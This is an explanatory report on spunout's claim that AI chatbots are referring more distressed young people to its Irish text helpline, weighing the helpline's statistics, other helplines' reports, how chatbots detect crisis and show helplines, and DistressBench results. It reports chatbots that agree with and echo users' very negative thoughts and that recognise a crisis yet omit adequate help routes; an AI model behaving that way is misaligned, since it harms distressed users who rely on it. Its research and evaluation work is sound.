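# Spunout's October 2026 report of distressed young people referred to its helpline by AI chatbots

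## What did spunout report, and how does its helpline work?

Text About It is a free, anonymous helpline in Ireland that anyone can contact by text or WhatsApp at any time. The youth organisation spunout runs it, and the Health Service Executive (HSE), Ireland's public health service, funds it. In October 2026 spunout said that AI chatbots were sending more young people to the helpline, and that these young people arrived in greater distress and took longer to calm. The chatbots are presumably general-purpose ones, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which were not built as mental health services.

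### The report of 22 October 2026

Casey (2026), in the Irish Examiner article *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, wrote that these young people were coming "at a higher rate of distress". In the summary under the headline, spunout says it "takes longer to de-escalate them" and bring them to a "cool, calm place", and that the helpline brings in the emergency services when it cannot manage that.

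The headline and standfirst give no count of referrals, percentage or comparison period, and they attribute the claim to the messaging service, not to a named person. The "rise" could be from three texters a week to six, or referrals could make up a sizeable share of more than 50,000 conversations a year.

It is unclear whom spunout was comparing when it described distress as "higher". Texters who come from a chatbot may be more distressed than those who come from Instagram or a Google search, which would be a finding about chatbots or about the people who confide in them. Or texters of every kind, including chatbot users, may be more distressed than they were a year or two ago, in which case the chatbots may have nothing to do with it.

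The October claim may combine two separate trends. *250,000 Conversations* (2026), spunout's May review of the helpline's first five years, covers both. Citing its data and insights from affiliates in the UK, the US and Canada, spunout described a consistent rise in referrals to text services through AI chatbots. It also described a "parallel trend" in which texters in general were arriving with more complex problems and higher distress, and needed longer conversations. Spunout did not link the extra distress to the people referred by chatbots. The closest it came was a remark that demand for skilled human support is growing "precisely as more people seek support through AI", which is about timing.

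The October report presented the two trends as one. Spunout may have looked separately at texters from chatbots in the intervening five months, or a speaker or the headline writer may have combined two observations. The published wording is compatible with both explanations.

It is also uncertain on what occasion spunout made the report. On the same day, the Irish parliament's Joint Committee on Education and Youth heard evidence on mental health supports in schools and youth settings. Niall Muldoon, the Ombudsman for Children, whose office handles complaints about public services for children, gave the committee his *Opening statement*. A youth helpline would be a likely witness at such a hearing, but spunout's attendance is unconfirmed.

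"Referral" also means less here than it does in a clinic, where a doctor usually sends a letter ahead. The chatbot only tells the user to contact a helpline, and may give the number. It sends the helpline no case notes or warning, so the user has to repeat anything they want the volunteer who answers to know.

### Who runs the helpline and who uses it

The helpline is only part of what spunout does. Its representatives told a committee of the Oireachtas (2022) that spunout was Ireland's youth information service, "run by young people for young people", with more than 150,000 readers a month. It has since added Navigator, a web tool that directs young people to local and national services.

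Text About It opened on 16 June 2020 and took 388 conversations that day. Its daily record is still the 654 conversations it took on 6 October 2020, when nationwide level 3 Covid-19 restrictions began. Mary Butler, the Minister for Mental Health, says in spunout's review that her department fully funds the service through the HSE.

Between June 2020 and June 2025, volunteers and staff held 250,000 conversations with texters and exchanged about 7.9 million messages, or about 32 per conversation. In a February statement, spunout (2026) counted 52,748 conversations in 2025, or about 145 a day, 9.4% more than the year before. With the total rising, the number of texters sent by chatbots would grow even if their share of all texters stayed the same.

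Spunout designed the service with young people in mind, but anyone can use it. Just over 55% of texters are aged 13 to 25, most commonly 18, and about one in ten is 45 or older. Women make up 70%. These percentages are based on far fewer than the full 250,000 conversations. Spunout's counts for ages 13 to 25 add up to 11,554. If those are 55% of the total, spunout knows the texter's age in only about 21,000 conversations, or one in twelve. These are most likely the texters who filled in the voluntary survey afterwards. Probably few of them broke off in the middle of a crisis, so the most distressed texters could have a different age profile.

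Anxiety is the most common topic, coming up in 27.6% of conversations, followed by stress (19.4%), isolation (17.6%), suicide (16.9%) and depression (15.9%). Most texters say they found the service through social media or a Google search. About a quarter said they texted because they had nobody else to talk to, and another quarter because they wanted someone who did not know them. About 60% said they were sharing the problem for the first time, though it is unclear whether someone who had already told a chatbot would say this.

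The helpline is busiest at night, with about 44% of conversations taking place between 8pm and 2am. The two hours before midnight account for about 41,000 of the 250,000 conversations, more than five times as many as the two hours after 6am. Sunday is the busiest day and December the busiest month. Most other services are closed at night but chatbots are still available, which is one reason a young person might use both a chatbot and the helpline in the same evening.

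### A conversation from first message to close

Volunteers usually answer the texts. Over the five years, 1,246 volunteers took part, alongside 67 staff. Each volunteer completes about 34 hours of training before their first conversation. The training covers how to listen by text, recognise and assess risk, and de-escalate a crisis, as well as when to make a safeguarding report. A clinical support team supervises conversations as they happen and guides any decision to escalate. Its members have backgrounds in psychology, mental health nursing, social work and psychotherapy.

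Spunout's *Get anonymous support 24/7 with our text message support service* describes the steps for new users. A texter sends a keyword to 50808 and receives two automated messages, one with the terms and conditions and one asking what is going on. They write a little about why they got in touch, then wait in a queue. Over the five years, 86% of texters reached a volunteer in under five minutes, though the wait can be longer at busy times.

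The volunteer introduces themselves, reflects back what the texter has written and invites them to say more at their own pace. The rest of the conversation is mostly questions and replies. The volunteer does not give clinical advice or tell the texter what to do, and the service does not offer therapy or long-term support. The two work towards a point where both feel that the texter is calm and safe. Towards the end, the volunteer may suggest other services. The texter can leave at any time by texting STOP.

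In spunout's model, the volunteer assesses risk throughout the conversation, because a person who starts with exam stress may mention suicide half an hour later. The assessment depends entirely on what the texter types. The volunteer cannot hear or see the texter, and if the texter has spent the evening confiding in a chatbot, the volunteer won't know what was said unless the texter describes it.

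Sophie Mae Harrington, who has volunteered since 2022, said in the Irish Examiner's *Text helpline sees record number of struggling people make contact* that volunteers try to keep conversations between 45 minutes and an hour. She said research had found no extra benefit beyond that, and longer conversations are likely to tire people out. This range is a target rather than a measured average, but it gives some idea of what "longer" might mean.

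At least one reason for longer conversations is unrelated to who referred the texter. Since the helpline added WhatsApp, spunout reports, texters have been sending detailed messages in full paragraphs instead of quick texts. spunout takes this as a sign that people need more space and patience, but it could equally be how people tend to write on WhatsApp. Either way, volunteers have more to read and answer, and a comparison of conversation lengths over time would have to account for the change.

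Harrington called the helpline, Text About It, primarily a crisis intervention service for people who are emotionally overwhelmed. The May review describes it as a listening service "rather than a clinical or crisis treatment service". These descriptions are compatible if "treatment" is the key word, since volunteers help people through the worst of a crisis and point them to further care but do not treat the underlying cause. Sinéad Keane, spunout's chief executive, has also said that no problem is too small, and some people text only for a chat. Many people are therefore highly distressed when they first text, but far from all, so volunteers could notice a change in the proportion who are.

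Some texters have wondered whether they were talking to a person. In December 2025 a woman told an Irish radio programme that the helpline's reply to her friend during a panic attack seemed to come from an AI and to egg her friend on. Citing confidentiality, spunout would not discuss the case, but it said that all conversations are direct person-to-person chats, according to The Journal's *SpunOut defends mental health texting service after questions about possible AI use*. It said it had 160 volunteers, supported in real time by clinical staff.

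Brian Stanley, a member of parliament, asked the Minister for Health for more detail, including about message triage, risk assessment, suggested responses and the supervision of counsellors, according to the HSE's *Question from Deputy Brian Stanley*. spunout's statement to The Journal is clear about who holds the conversation, but less clear about the software that might support it, which Stanley had asked about.

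### De-escalation and the emergency services

spunout defines de-escalation as reducing immediate risk, helping the texter regulate their emotions, and enabling them to identify next steps toward safety. A conversation can meet this definition even if the texter is still very unhappy when it ends.

In its May definition of de-escalation, spunout lists "referral to emergency services when needed" among the possible next steps. In its October account, the helpline turned to the emergency services when it could not bring someone to a calm place. A texter who agrees that an ambulance should come might therefore count as de-escalated under the May definition but not in the October account.

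The best-known figure in the May review is the 90% de-escalation rate. According to spunout, 30,087 people contacted the helpline about suicide over the five years, and volunteers and clinical staff safely de-escalated 90% of those conversations. It does not explain how it calculated that figure. Over the same period, it coordinated 2,922 emergency interventions, in which staff called the emergency services because someone was at immediate risk. Subtracting 2,922 from 30,087 leaves 90.3% of the total. The match may be a coincidence, and it is imperfect because some interventions concerned immediate harm other than suicide, but spunout may have counted a conversation as de-escalated whenever it ended without an emergency call. If so, the figure shows how often staff judged an emergency call unnecessary, not how distressed people were at the end. The review also reports no follow-up of texters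 in the days afterwards.

The number of people is also puzzling, because spunout gives 30,087 as 17%, yet 17% of 250,000 would be 42,500. The percentage must have a smaller base of about 177,000, which could be the number of conversations with a coded topic or the number of separate people who texted. The published statistics are therefore too imprecise to test claims that compare one group of texters with another.

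When a texter, or someone else, appears to be at imminent risk, the team contacts the emergency services, who decide how and when to respond. Keane told the Irish Examiner that the helpline asks the National Ambulance Service to make a call-out. The Children First Act 2015 also limits anonymity by requiring the helpline to report certain concerns about children to Tusla, the state's child and family agency. The helpline made 1,303 such reports in the five years.

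Emergency interventions are rare, at just over one in every hundred conversations, but they are becoming more frequent. In May spunout reported that they had risen 30% over the past year, and that conversations involving imminent risk had risen 29%. It said interventions in the first quarter of 2026 were up 72% "compared to 2025", without saying whether it meant the same quarter or the whole year. These increases far exceed the 9.4% growth in conversations and are the strongest statistical evidence that texters are arriving in a worse state. But they cover all texters, not only those referred by chatbots, and a more cautious policy on when to call an ambulance would also increase the number of interventions.

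### What spunout tells young people about chatbots

spunout has advice for young people who are thinking of confiding in a chatbot, and it does not amount to a ban. In spunout's *Things to consider before using AI chatbots for your mental health* the appeal comes first. Chatbots answer at once and at any hour, they feel anonymous, their language is warm, and some people find it easier to open up to one before they talk to a person. Several of these are also the reasons that texters give for using Text About It.

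Spunout also warns that a chatbot can sound confident and be wrong. The company behind it may store or review conversations, so they are less private than they feel. Many chatbots tend to agree with users and copy their tone, and spunout worries that they will repeat and approve of a person's very negative thoughts. It adds that a chatbot cannot feel empathy, however caring its language, and cannot effectively replace a connection with a real person.

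Spunout warns that in a crisis chatbots can miss emotional cues and "won't know if you are unsafe or need immediate help", and that they cannot contact the emergency services or connect the user with a real person. The claim that they won't know is hard to reconcile with the October report. If chatbots are referring distressed young people to a helpline, they are at least sometimes responding to signs of distress in what the user types. It would be more accurate to say that a chatbot may miss the danger, and that a young person should not rely on it to detect it.

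Spunout recommends Text About It to anyone who wants to talk to a person straight away. In a suicide or self-harm emergency, spunout tells people to call 999 or 112, or go to the nearest hospital emergency department, as soon as possible.

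## How good is the evidence for a rise, and do other helplines see one?

Text About It probably has no technical way to tell that a chatbot referred someone. A message to 50808 looks the same whether the sender found the number on a school poster or in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT*, the company does not share users' conversations with crisis lines, and counsellors cannot view users' accounts. The helpline therefore depends on what texters choose to tell it during the conversation or in the voluntary survey afterwards.

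Volunteers can only know that a chatbot referred a texter if it comes up in the conversation. Someone in the middle of a panic attack has little reason to explain where they got the number, and a volunteer assessing risk has more urgent questions. The longer they talk, the more likely the texter is to mention that ChatGPT suggested getting in touch. Long conversations would then be overrepresented among the known chatbot referrals, even if chatbot users took no longer to calm than anyone else. This is a real problem for the October claim that these texters take longer, unless volunteers ask everyone how they found the helpline at about the same point in the conversation.

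The survey probably misses many of the most distressed texters, including those whose conversation ended with an ambulance on its way. If the people chatbots refer are in a worse state than other texters, the survey will undercount them.

Other text lines have the same difficulty. *Listening to Shout user feedback at scale* (Piwek, 2026) analyses close to 40,000 written comments that texters left in 2024 and 2025 for Shout, a volunteer-led text line in the UK. Shout had about 1.2 million conversations over roughly the same two years, or about thirty for every comment. Piwek warns that satisfied texters may be more likely to leave feedback.

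### Spunout's figures on how texters found the helpline

In its May review, spunout published a chart of how young people had heard about Text About It. The counts add up to 27,102 answers, about one for every nine of the 250,000 conversations. The chart has six categories: Google search, media or social media, a medical or mental health professional, a family member or friend, school or college, and "Other". None is for chatbots, so texters who came from ChatGPT presumably chose "Other" or whatever seemed closest. Someone who had been talking to Gemini, Google's chatbot, could reasonably have picked "Google search".

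The figures are also inconsistent. In the text beside the chart, spunout says that 56% of texters found the service through social media, 29% through Google and 10% through family or friends. In the chart, the longest bar represents 11,416 answers and is labelled 37.93%, but 11,416 out of 27,102 is 42.1%. The other five percentages match their counts, and the printed shares add up to only 95.8%, so the mistake is almost certainly in that label. Instagram's share in the next chart is also 37.93%, and somebody may have copied the figure across.

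Even with the label corrected, the chart does not match the text. No bar is close to 56%, and the two longest add up to 76% of answers, while the text puts social media and Google together at 85%. Spunout may have taken the percentages in the text from another year or another set of answers.

The second chart, on social media platforms, shows that texters don't always fit the category they are counted under. Its 10,054 answers include 1,019 for news articles, 81 for radio and 315 for Google, which has its own category in the first chart. If a few hundred people who came through Google were counted under social media, people who came through a chatbot could be in almost any category.

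The chart's main weakness is the period it covers. It gives a single total for June 2020 to June 2025, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, almost halfway through. Without a breakdown by year, the chart cannot show a trend for any route, and it stops sixteen months before the October report. Assuming that "Other" is one of the four short bars, it accounts for at most 2,097 answers, or 7.7%. That limits how many respondents could have chosen "Other" because of a chatbot over the five years, but it can't be used to estimate the number in 2026.

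Spunout must therefore have relied on something else for the "consistent rise" in chatbot referrals that it described in May. Elsewhere in the review it lists its sources as routine service monitoring, usage metrics, anonymised insights from conversations, and the survey. Any of these could include mentions of chatbots. For example, spunout could easily count the conversations in which a texter types "ChatGPT", although that would also include people who came to the helpline some other way. But spunout has not said what it counted, or published a starting figure to check the rise against.

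### What staff could notice, and what could mislead them

The claim may come from the impressions of staff, which deserve some weight here. If one in every hundred of last year's 52,748 conversations had started with a chatbot's suggestion, that would be about ten a week. A volunteer who does an occasional shift would hardly notice if that number doubled, but the clinical supervisors, who watch conversations as they happen, probably would. The survey would show the change less clearly, because if one texter in nine answered it, it would include only about one of those ten conversations in a typical week.

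Staff may also have become more alert to chatbots, which have often been in the news. A volunteer who has read about them is more likely to ask whether one referred the texter, or to remember a passing mention. Suppose chatbots send 5% of texters throughout the year and volunteers find out about one in five of them, so the helpline records 1%. If volunteers start asking and find out about two in five, the recorded share doubles to 2% without any change in who is texting.

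In July 2026 Child Helpline International (2026), a network of more than 150 helplines, issued guidelines on children's use of AI for emotional support. The guidelines advise counsellors, where appropriate and within agreed protocols, to ask whether the child has talked to an AI about the problem and, if so, to note the platform, roughly what was said, and whether the AI behaved harmfully. This will produce better records in the long run, but in the first year the number of contacts recorded as involving AI will rise sharply at any helpline that was not asking before.

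The guidelines came out after spunout's May review, so they cannot explain the rise it described. They could have contributed to the stronger claim in October if the helpline had adopted something similar by then, but it is unclear whether it had.

Spunout used the May review to ask for multi-year funding, and the passage on AI leads to the argument that chatbots cannot replace human support. Spunout may well be right about that, but an organisation asking for money will tend to choose figures that show need. The review includes five percentages for rising risk and none for chatbot referrals, which suggests that Spunout either had no firm number or did not think it was impressive.

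### Route, distress and time to calm

To show that chatbots are sending young people who are more distressed and take longer to calm, Spunout would need three measurements for the same texters: how they reached the helpline, how distressed they were at the start, and how long they took to calm down. It is known to record how texters reached the helpline, for those who answer the question, but it has published no category for chatbots.

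It is less clear that it measures distress at the start. Volunteers assess risk throughout each conversation, and spunout counts the conversations in which a texter is at imminent risk. It also counts its child protection reports to Tusla, which rose 39% over the past year. According to spunout, these reports were up 247% in the first quarter of 2026 "since Text About It was launched". The helpline opened in mid-June 2020, and it is unclear which part of that first year spunout used for the comparison.

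Spunout takes these increases, together with the rise in emergency interventions, as evidence of "higher acuity of need, not simply increased volume". But risk and distress are different. Someone having a panic attack may be extremely distressed but in no danger, while someone who has decided on suicide can write calmly. A volunteer may also identify the risk forty minutes into the conversation, which is weak evidence of how the texter felt on arrival.

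Spunout says that volunteers spent 89,019 hours in direct conversation with texters over the five years. Dividing that by 250,000 conversations gives about 21 minutes each, well short of the 45 minutes to an hour that volunteers aim for. Many conversations probably end early because the texter stops replying. The total may also leave out hours worked by staff, or include time when volunteers were talking to two people at once. The average therefore doesn't show how long a typical conversation lasts, and Spunout hasn't published how it has changed over time.

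Even an exact conversation length would not show how long a texter took to become calm. A texter might leave angry after five minutes, or feel better after twenty and stay to talk about college. To measure time to calm, someone has to judge when the texter's distress fell, and nothing spunout has published indicates that it does this.

It could be done from the words alone. In *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*, Mazzer, Curll and colleagues analysed the language of crisis helpline chats to track how people's mental state changed during the conversation. A similar method could score a texter's opening messages at Text About It and find where the language settles. It should also be possible to link that score to a survey answer. When texters complained that a conversation had ended abruptly or felt robotic, Piwek's team at Shout went back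 to those conversations to see what the volunteers had done.

### Spunout's affiliates abroad

Spunout cited insights from affiliates in the UK, the US and Canada but did not name them. They most likely belong to the network around Crisis Text Line, the American nonprofit that began offering crisis support by text in 2013. The UK affiliate is probably Shout, and the Canadian one Kids Help Phone. In an August press release, Crisis Text Line (2026) said that it and its partners in Canada, the UK and Ireland had held more than 17 million conversations. It also said that its volunteers bring texters "from a hot moment to a cool calm", so the "cool, calm place" in Casey's report appears to be the network's standard phrase for the end of a successful conversation.

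Crisis Text Line representative Kelly Zuromski said in October 2026 that people who had learned about the service through chatbots had already contacted it, but the service has not publicly confirmed how many. The remark appears in UA.News' *In 35% of test dialogues, chatbots did not direct people in crisis*, a summary of Nix's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (2026) in TIME. Zuromski added that it was still an open question how a chatbot should responsibly hand a user over to a human, and how effective such recommendations are. The remark does not establish a rise, and Zuromski did not compare these texters with others.

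Crisis Text Line's other publications do not give a figure for chatbot referrals. Its *Annual Trends* reports that people reached out more than 1.5 million times in 2025, a record, and that suicide was the topic texters under 18 discussed most. Crisis Text Line has data scientists who study conversations on a large scale, so it could probably produce a referral figure. Piwek's analysis of Shout's feedback also lacks a figure for such referrals.

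These statements are also weaker support for spunout's claim than they seem. Spunout had already drawn on its affiliates in May, when it described a consistent rise. If Crisis Text Line was one of them, Zuromski's remark in October may come from the same observations, and it would be wrong to count the two as separate confirmations. Helplines outside the network provide a better test.

### Helplines outside the network

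The most useful evidence of this kind comes from Better Internet for Kids' *Helpline early warning meeting 12th March 2026* (2026), the minutes of an online meeting of helplines from 20 European countries. Better Internet for Kids is a European Union programme on children's online safety. The representatives took turns describing what they had seen, and those from eight countries mentioned or suspected that people were coming to them from AI tools.

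| Country | What its helpline reported in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Italy | More and more emails from users whom ChatGPT had told to contact the helpline; some contacted the foundation instead |
| Estonia | More callers coming from AI tools, especially ChatGPT |
| Belgium | More children and young people making contact, often after finding the helpline through AI tools |
| UK | "Lots of users" coming from ChatGPT, particularly victims of sextortion |
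| Cyprus | AI tools referring people to the helpline |
| Portugal | ChatGPT recommending the helpline to users |
| Germany | A caller who had checked their eating with ChatGPT for three days before it told them to contact the helpline |
| Norway | A peak in website views without a matching rise in contacts; AI tools a possible reason |

The helplines in Italy and Estonia said outright that referrals from chatbots had increased. Belgium's came close to saying so, and the others said only that such referrals were happening. None of the eight gave a number. But the helplines have different staff and work in different languages, and most of them apparently noticed the referrals without being asked to look for them. It is therefore hard to attribute the whole pattern to one organisation's enthusiasm or one badly worded survey. This is the best reason to believe that spunout is right about referrals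 in general.

The resemblance to Text About It is limited, though. Most of these helplines deal with online safety, and their typical cases are grooming, images shared without consent, and sextortion, which is blackmail over intimate pictures. A boy who asks ChatGPT what to do about a blackmailer and gets the number of a specialist helpline is using it much like a search engine. He may be terrified, but the helpline's minutes do not describe boys like him as more distressed than those who found the number on Google.

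The minutes include no report of chatbot referrals from the Irish representative, who spoke about AI-altered images and the attention that Australia's social media ban was getting. They include none from the remaining eleven countries either. The minutes give each helpline only a few lines, so this is weak evidence that the helplines were not seeing any.

The Norwegian case involves website traffic, which does not depend on what callers remember to mention. Links from ChatGPT often include a tag that identifies it as the source, so a helpline can count those visits. But the extra visitors in Norway evidently did not all get in touch. Some users may follow a referral to the website and go no further.

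The Swedish helpline reported that more young people are using AI to write their messages to it. Counsellors at the Danish helpline said this makes it hard to estimate a young person's age and ability to understand an answer from their messages. It would also make distress harder to judge, because a message that ChatGPT has tidied up may sound calmer than the person who sent it, or describe their feelings more fully than they would have. Spunout has taken the long, detailed messages that texters now send on WhatsApp as a sign of greater need, but a chatbot may have helped write some of them.

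Slovakia's IPčko, which offers young people psychological help online, by phone and in person, is the only service to report a percentage increase. Veronika Čuláková Tóthová, who heads its crisis line, told SITA, a Slovak news agency, that people were increasingly writing that they had looked to AI for answers to their difficulties. In some cases the AI had explicitly recommended the crisis line. "Such cases" rose 74% from the first half of 2025 to the second.

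It is unclear whether these cases were people whom an AI had sent to IPčko or the larger group who had asked an AI first and then found IPčko by themselves. There is also no base number, so a 74% rise could mean going from 50 cases to 87. IPčko can evidently count narrow topics, since it recorded 317 contacts about the fear of losing access to social media, but it did not publish the equivalent figure for AI. Its total contacts grew by 26% over the year, so greater volume alone is unlikely to have produced the 74% rise, though more attentive staff could account for part of it.

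Accounts from further afield are individual reports. At the Hyderabad centre of Tele-MANAS, India's national mental health helpline, the senior psychologist P Jawahar Lal Nehru described callers who had spent hours talking to ChatGPT before it finally suggested that they ring. South First's *Youngsters turn to AI for mental health* (April 2026) includes his account but no count of such callers. The state's Tele-MANAS service took 60,306 calls in 2025, down from 71,427 the year before, so chatbot referrals can be common enough for staff to remark on even while total calls are falling.

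Gabrielle Shaw, chief executive of the UK's National Association for People Abused in Childhood, has described something similar among survivors of abuse. According to eWeek's *ChatGPT as a First Step in Reporting Organised and Ritual Abuse*, some callers over the previous six to twelve months had said explicitly that ChatGPT directed them to seek help after they used it for "therapy and exploration". Some of those survivors had struggled for decades to talk about the abuse. Such a referral may follow weeks of talking to a chatbot and need not come during a crisis.

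### Contacts about a chatbot

Helplines also hear from people whose problem involves a chatbot. The German helpline mentioned in the March minutes had several such callers. Some worried that they were addicted to AI. One girl had deleted all her friends on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and felt that she had lost every friend at once. A teenage boy was in love with an AI character and felt guilty because he also had a girlfriend. A chatbot may or may not have referred these young people to the helpline.

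Childline, the UK helpline for children, gave PoliticsHome the example of a 12-year-old girl who contacted it after ChatGPT told her she might have anxiety or depression and she began to wonder whether it was true. There is no indication that ChatGPT referred her to Childline.

In the United States, the Idaho Crisis and Suicide Hotline, a member of the national 988 lifeline, said in January 2026 that it was getting more reports of people relying on AI for crisis support. Its counsellors were concerned that relationships with chatbots could make people less willing to seek therapy, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Teenagers relying on AI chatbots for mental health care, emotional support* (2026). If anything, this is a concern that fewer people will reach human help. Neither the 988 lifeline nor Lifeline Australia appears to have published a national figure for callers referred by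 chatbots.

Samaritans, the UK suicide prevention charity, says in its February policy briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026) that more people in the UK are turning to chatbots for their mental health. It also says it is researching how people use AI to seek support for self-harm and suicide. The briefing doesn't include a count of callers who came from a chatbot.

These distinctions are easy to lose in a busy helpline's records. Child Helpline International suggests asking whether the child has talked to an AI about the problem. All of these young people would answer yes, but so would someone who had talked to ChatGPT and then found the helpline through a poster. To count referrals, a helpline has to ask separately where the person got the number. If Text About It's volunteers note every mention of AI, an increase in those notes could just mean that more young people use chatbots.

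### Whether anyone else reports greater distress

No other helpline has said publicly that people referred by chatbots are more distressed than its other contacts or take longer to calm, so spunout is the only source for this part of the October report. The callers in Hyderabad had talked to ChatGPT for hours and the German caller had used it for three days, which might suggest serious trouble, but neither service compared them with anyone else.

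Several services do report that their contacts in general are in a worse state. IPčko dealt with 2,311 acute suicidal crises in 2025, more than in 2024. Its crisis line can answer only about a quarter of the attempts to reach it, and its director, Marek Madro, wondered whether it had found more crises because it had answered more calls. This is less of a concern for Text About It, which reaches most of its texters quickly, but changes in staffing or waiting times could still affect how many people in crisis stay long enough for a volunteer to identify the danger.

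Overnight text conversations with young people at Canada's Kids Help Phone rose 24% in the first half of 2026 from the same period a year earlier, according to AM800 CKLW's *'Something is going on with young people today'*. This figure measures overnight demand rather than how distressed the young people were.

The closest parallel to spunout's emergency figures comes from Kids Helpline in Australia, which made 5,190 crisis interventions in 2025. In these cases, a counsellor contacts the emergency services or child protection authorities because a young person is at immediate risk. AAP's *Youths reach breaking point before seeking counselling* reports a 350% increase since 2018 and links the trend to the stigma of asking for help. The comparison starts four years before ChatGPT was released, so at least some of the growth in severe cases at youth helplines may have begun without chatbots.

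## When does a chatbot send someone to a helpline?

A chatbot's model may give a helpline's name or number in its reply, or a separate detection system may show a banner on the screen. In both cases, the user has to write something that suggests risk, the software has to recognise it and show a suitable helpline, and the user then has to make contact alone. Some people drop out at each step, so those who reach Text About It this way are probably a small share of those who tell a chatbot they are struggling.

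### Recognising the risk

Some users write plainly that they want to die. Others say that everything feels heavy or that they can't see the point any more, which could mean suicidal thoughts or a bad week. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, calls users' intentions in such conversations "often genuinely ambiguous".

The signs can also build up over several conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI described safety summaries, which let ChatGPT consider worrying things a user wrote in earlier chats. With the summaries, OpenAI's measure of safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably got details wrong.

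Companies train the models to recognise these signs, respond with support and suggest seeking help. OpenAI and Anthropic also run detection systems alongside the model. According to Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, the banner that appears during some conversations comes from "a separate detection system, not from Claude directly". The user can dismiss it, and it won't appear again for about two hours.

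ChatGPT shows a similar message, headed "Help is available" or "Just checking in", when OpenAI's systems detect content that may relate to mental or emotional distress. The pages a person reads in Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, can also trigger it. So a texter who says ChatGPT suggested the helpline may have confided in it for hours, or may only have been reading a web page about depression.

### How an Irish user could be shown Text About It

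Once the software detects a risk, it needs to offer a helpline the user can reach. Many platforms find one through ThroughLine, a New Zealand company whose directory lists more than 1,500 crisis services in over 170 countries. ThroughLine says it maintains the directory daily. A platform can connect its software to the directory, which selects services by the user's location. Anyone can also search the directory on ThroughLine's website, Find A Helpline.

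OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they use ThroughLine and choose helplines by location. Anthropic also has its own version of the Find A Helpline site for Claude users. Character.AI named ThroughLine as a partner in an email to the journalist Stephanie Hepburn, who edits the crisis care publication CrisisTalk. Hepburn reported in *After Suicide, Mom Discovers Daughter’s ChatGPT Log* that she needed several clicks to reach Character.AI's resources when she tested the app. Google's Gemini consistently gave her resources, but it is unclear whether they came from ThroughLine.

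Find A Helpline's directory page *'Text About It' by spunout* lists the service as available throughout Ireland. A chatbot that searches the directory for a user in Ireland should therefore find it. This is an inference, though a fairly safe one, because the help pages for ChatGPT and Claude do not name the Irish services the chatbots show. Text About It may not come first, since Ireland has other helplines, including Samaritans, and Find A Helpline uses an algorithm to rank its recommendations.

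In September 2025, ChatGPT referred Americans to the 988 lifeline and people in the UK to Samaritans, but gave users in other countries the address of Find A Helpline, a directory, according to *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), an article in the American education technology magazine THE Journal. An Irish user had to open the directory and choose a service. OpenAI has since added local helplines that users can contact with one click. This change could have increased the number of ChatGPT users who reach Text About It even if no more of them were in distress.

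A model can also name a helpline from its training data or a web search instead of a directory, but this is less dependable. Hepburn found that ChatGPT's voice mode offered no resources even when she used explicitly suicidal language, while the text version offered them every time. When she prompted the voice mode for resources, it gave the American lifeline's old, longer number instead of 988. Both modes ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, but the test shows that one product can respond differently to the same words depending on whether the user speaks or types them.

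The young person then has to contact the helpline themselves, which means leaving the chatbot, opening a messaging app, writing to strangers and waiting. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes anything on to the helpline, although newer features such as OpenAI's Trusted Contact can involve someone the user has chosen. The 50808 number may also not work on some smaller Irish networks, including An Post and 48. Their customers have to use WhatsApp or text an ordinary mobile number, which they may have to pay for.

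### DistressBench: what models do after recognising a crisis

The most detailed recent test of this process comes from Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors (19 in total, according to UA.News) wrote the user's side of each conversation.

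For each conversation, a clinician also listed what a good reply should do, usually as nine or ten criteria. One might be to acknowledge the user's pain, another to give the number of a crisis line. An AI model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the drafted criteria and added many of their own. They weighted each criterion from 1 to 20 by its importance in that conversation. A reply's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight, so a reply that meets criteria weighted 18 and 12 but misses one weighted 10 scores 30 out of 40, or 75%.

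Three AI models judged each reply, and the majority decided the verdict. Their verdicts agreed with individual clinicians' slightly more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. A different panel of AI judges was stricter but ranked the tested models in almost the same order.

The median model scored 71.4% and the best scored 88.4%, compared with 98.7% for reference answers that the clinicians had written with access to the criteria. Models rarely wrote anything harmful or moralising. They did much worse on de-escalation (offering practical steps to reduce distress). The median model met only 46% of the weighted criteria for de-escalation, compared with 70.3% for crisis resources.

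Rein and colleagues found that in 12,824 (35.3%) of the 36,337 conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one of the resource criteria. Sometimes the model named a general crisis line when the clinician wanted a more specific service or safety step. UA.News described the result more broadly, reporting that in about 35% of the test dialogues the models recognised distress but did not offer useful resources, such as crisis hotlines. The standfirst of Nix's TIME article also said that chatbots frequently fail to refer users to resources.

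The researchers examined a random sample of 200 of these failures. In 94.5% of them, the chatbot offered some route to human help, and in 77% it named a crisis line or an emergency service. In 8%, it offered no route adequate to the risk. If the sample is typical, about 2% of the recognised conversations contained no route to human help, and at least 8% never mentioned a crisis line or an emergency service. Chatbots therefore refer people in obvious crisis much more often than the headlines suggest, though their referrals are often incomplete.

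The 36,337 conversations are about two-thirds of those that could have qualified. In the remaining third, the reply missed at least one criterion for recognising the crisis. That does not always mean the model overlooked the danger, because the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can simply act on it. They agreed less about recognition than about any other part of the test.

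The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini scored within about ten percentage points of one another.

| Model | Company | Weighted criteria met | Conversations with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (highest score) | Meta | 88.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 76.4% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 73.6% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 72.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 71.6% | 2.2% |
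| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 71.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 69.4% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 68.9% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 68.8% | 2.1% |
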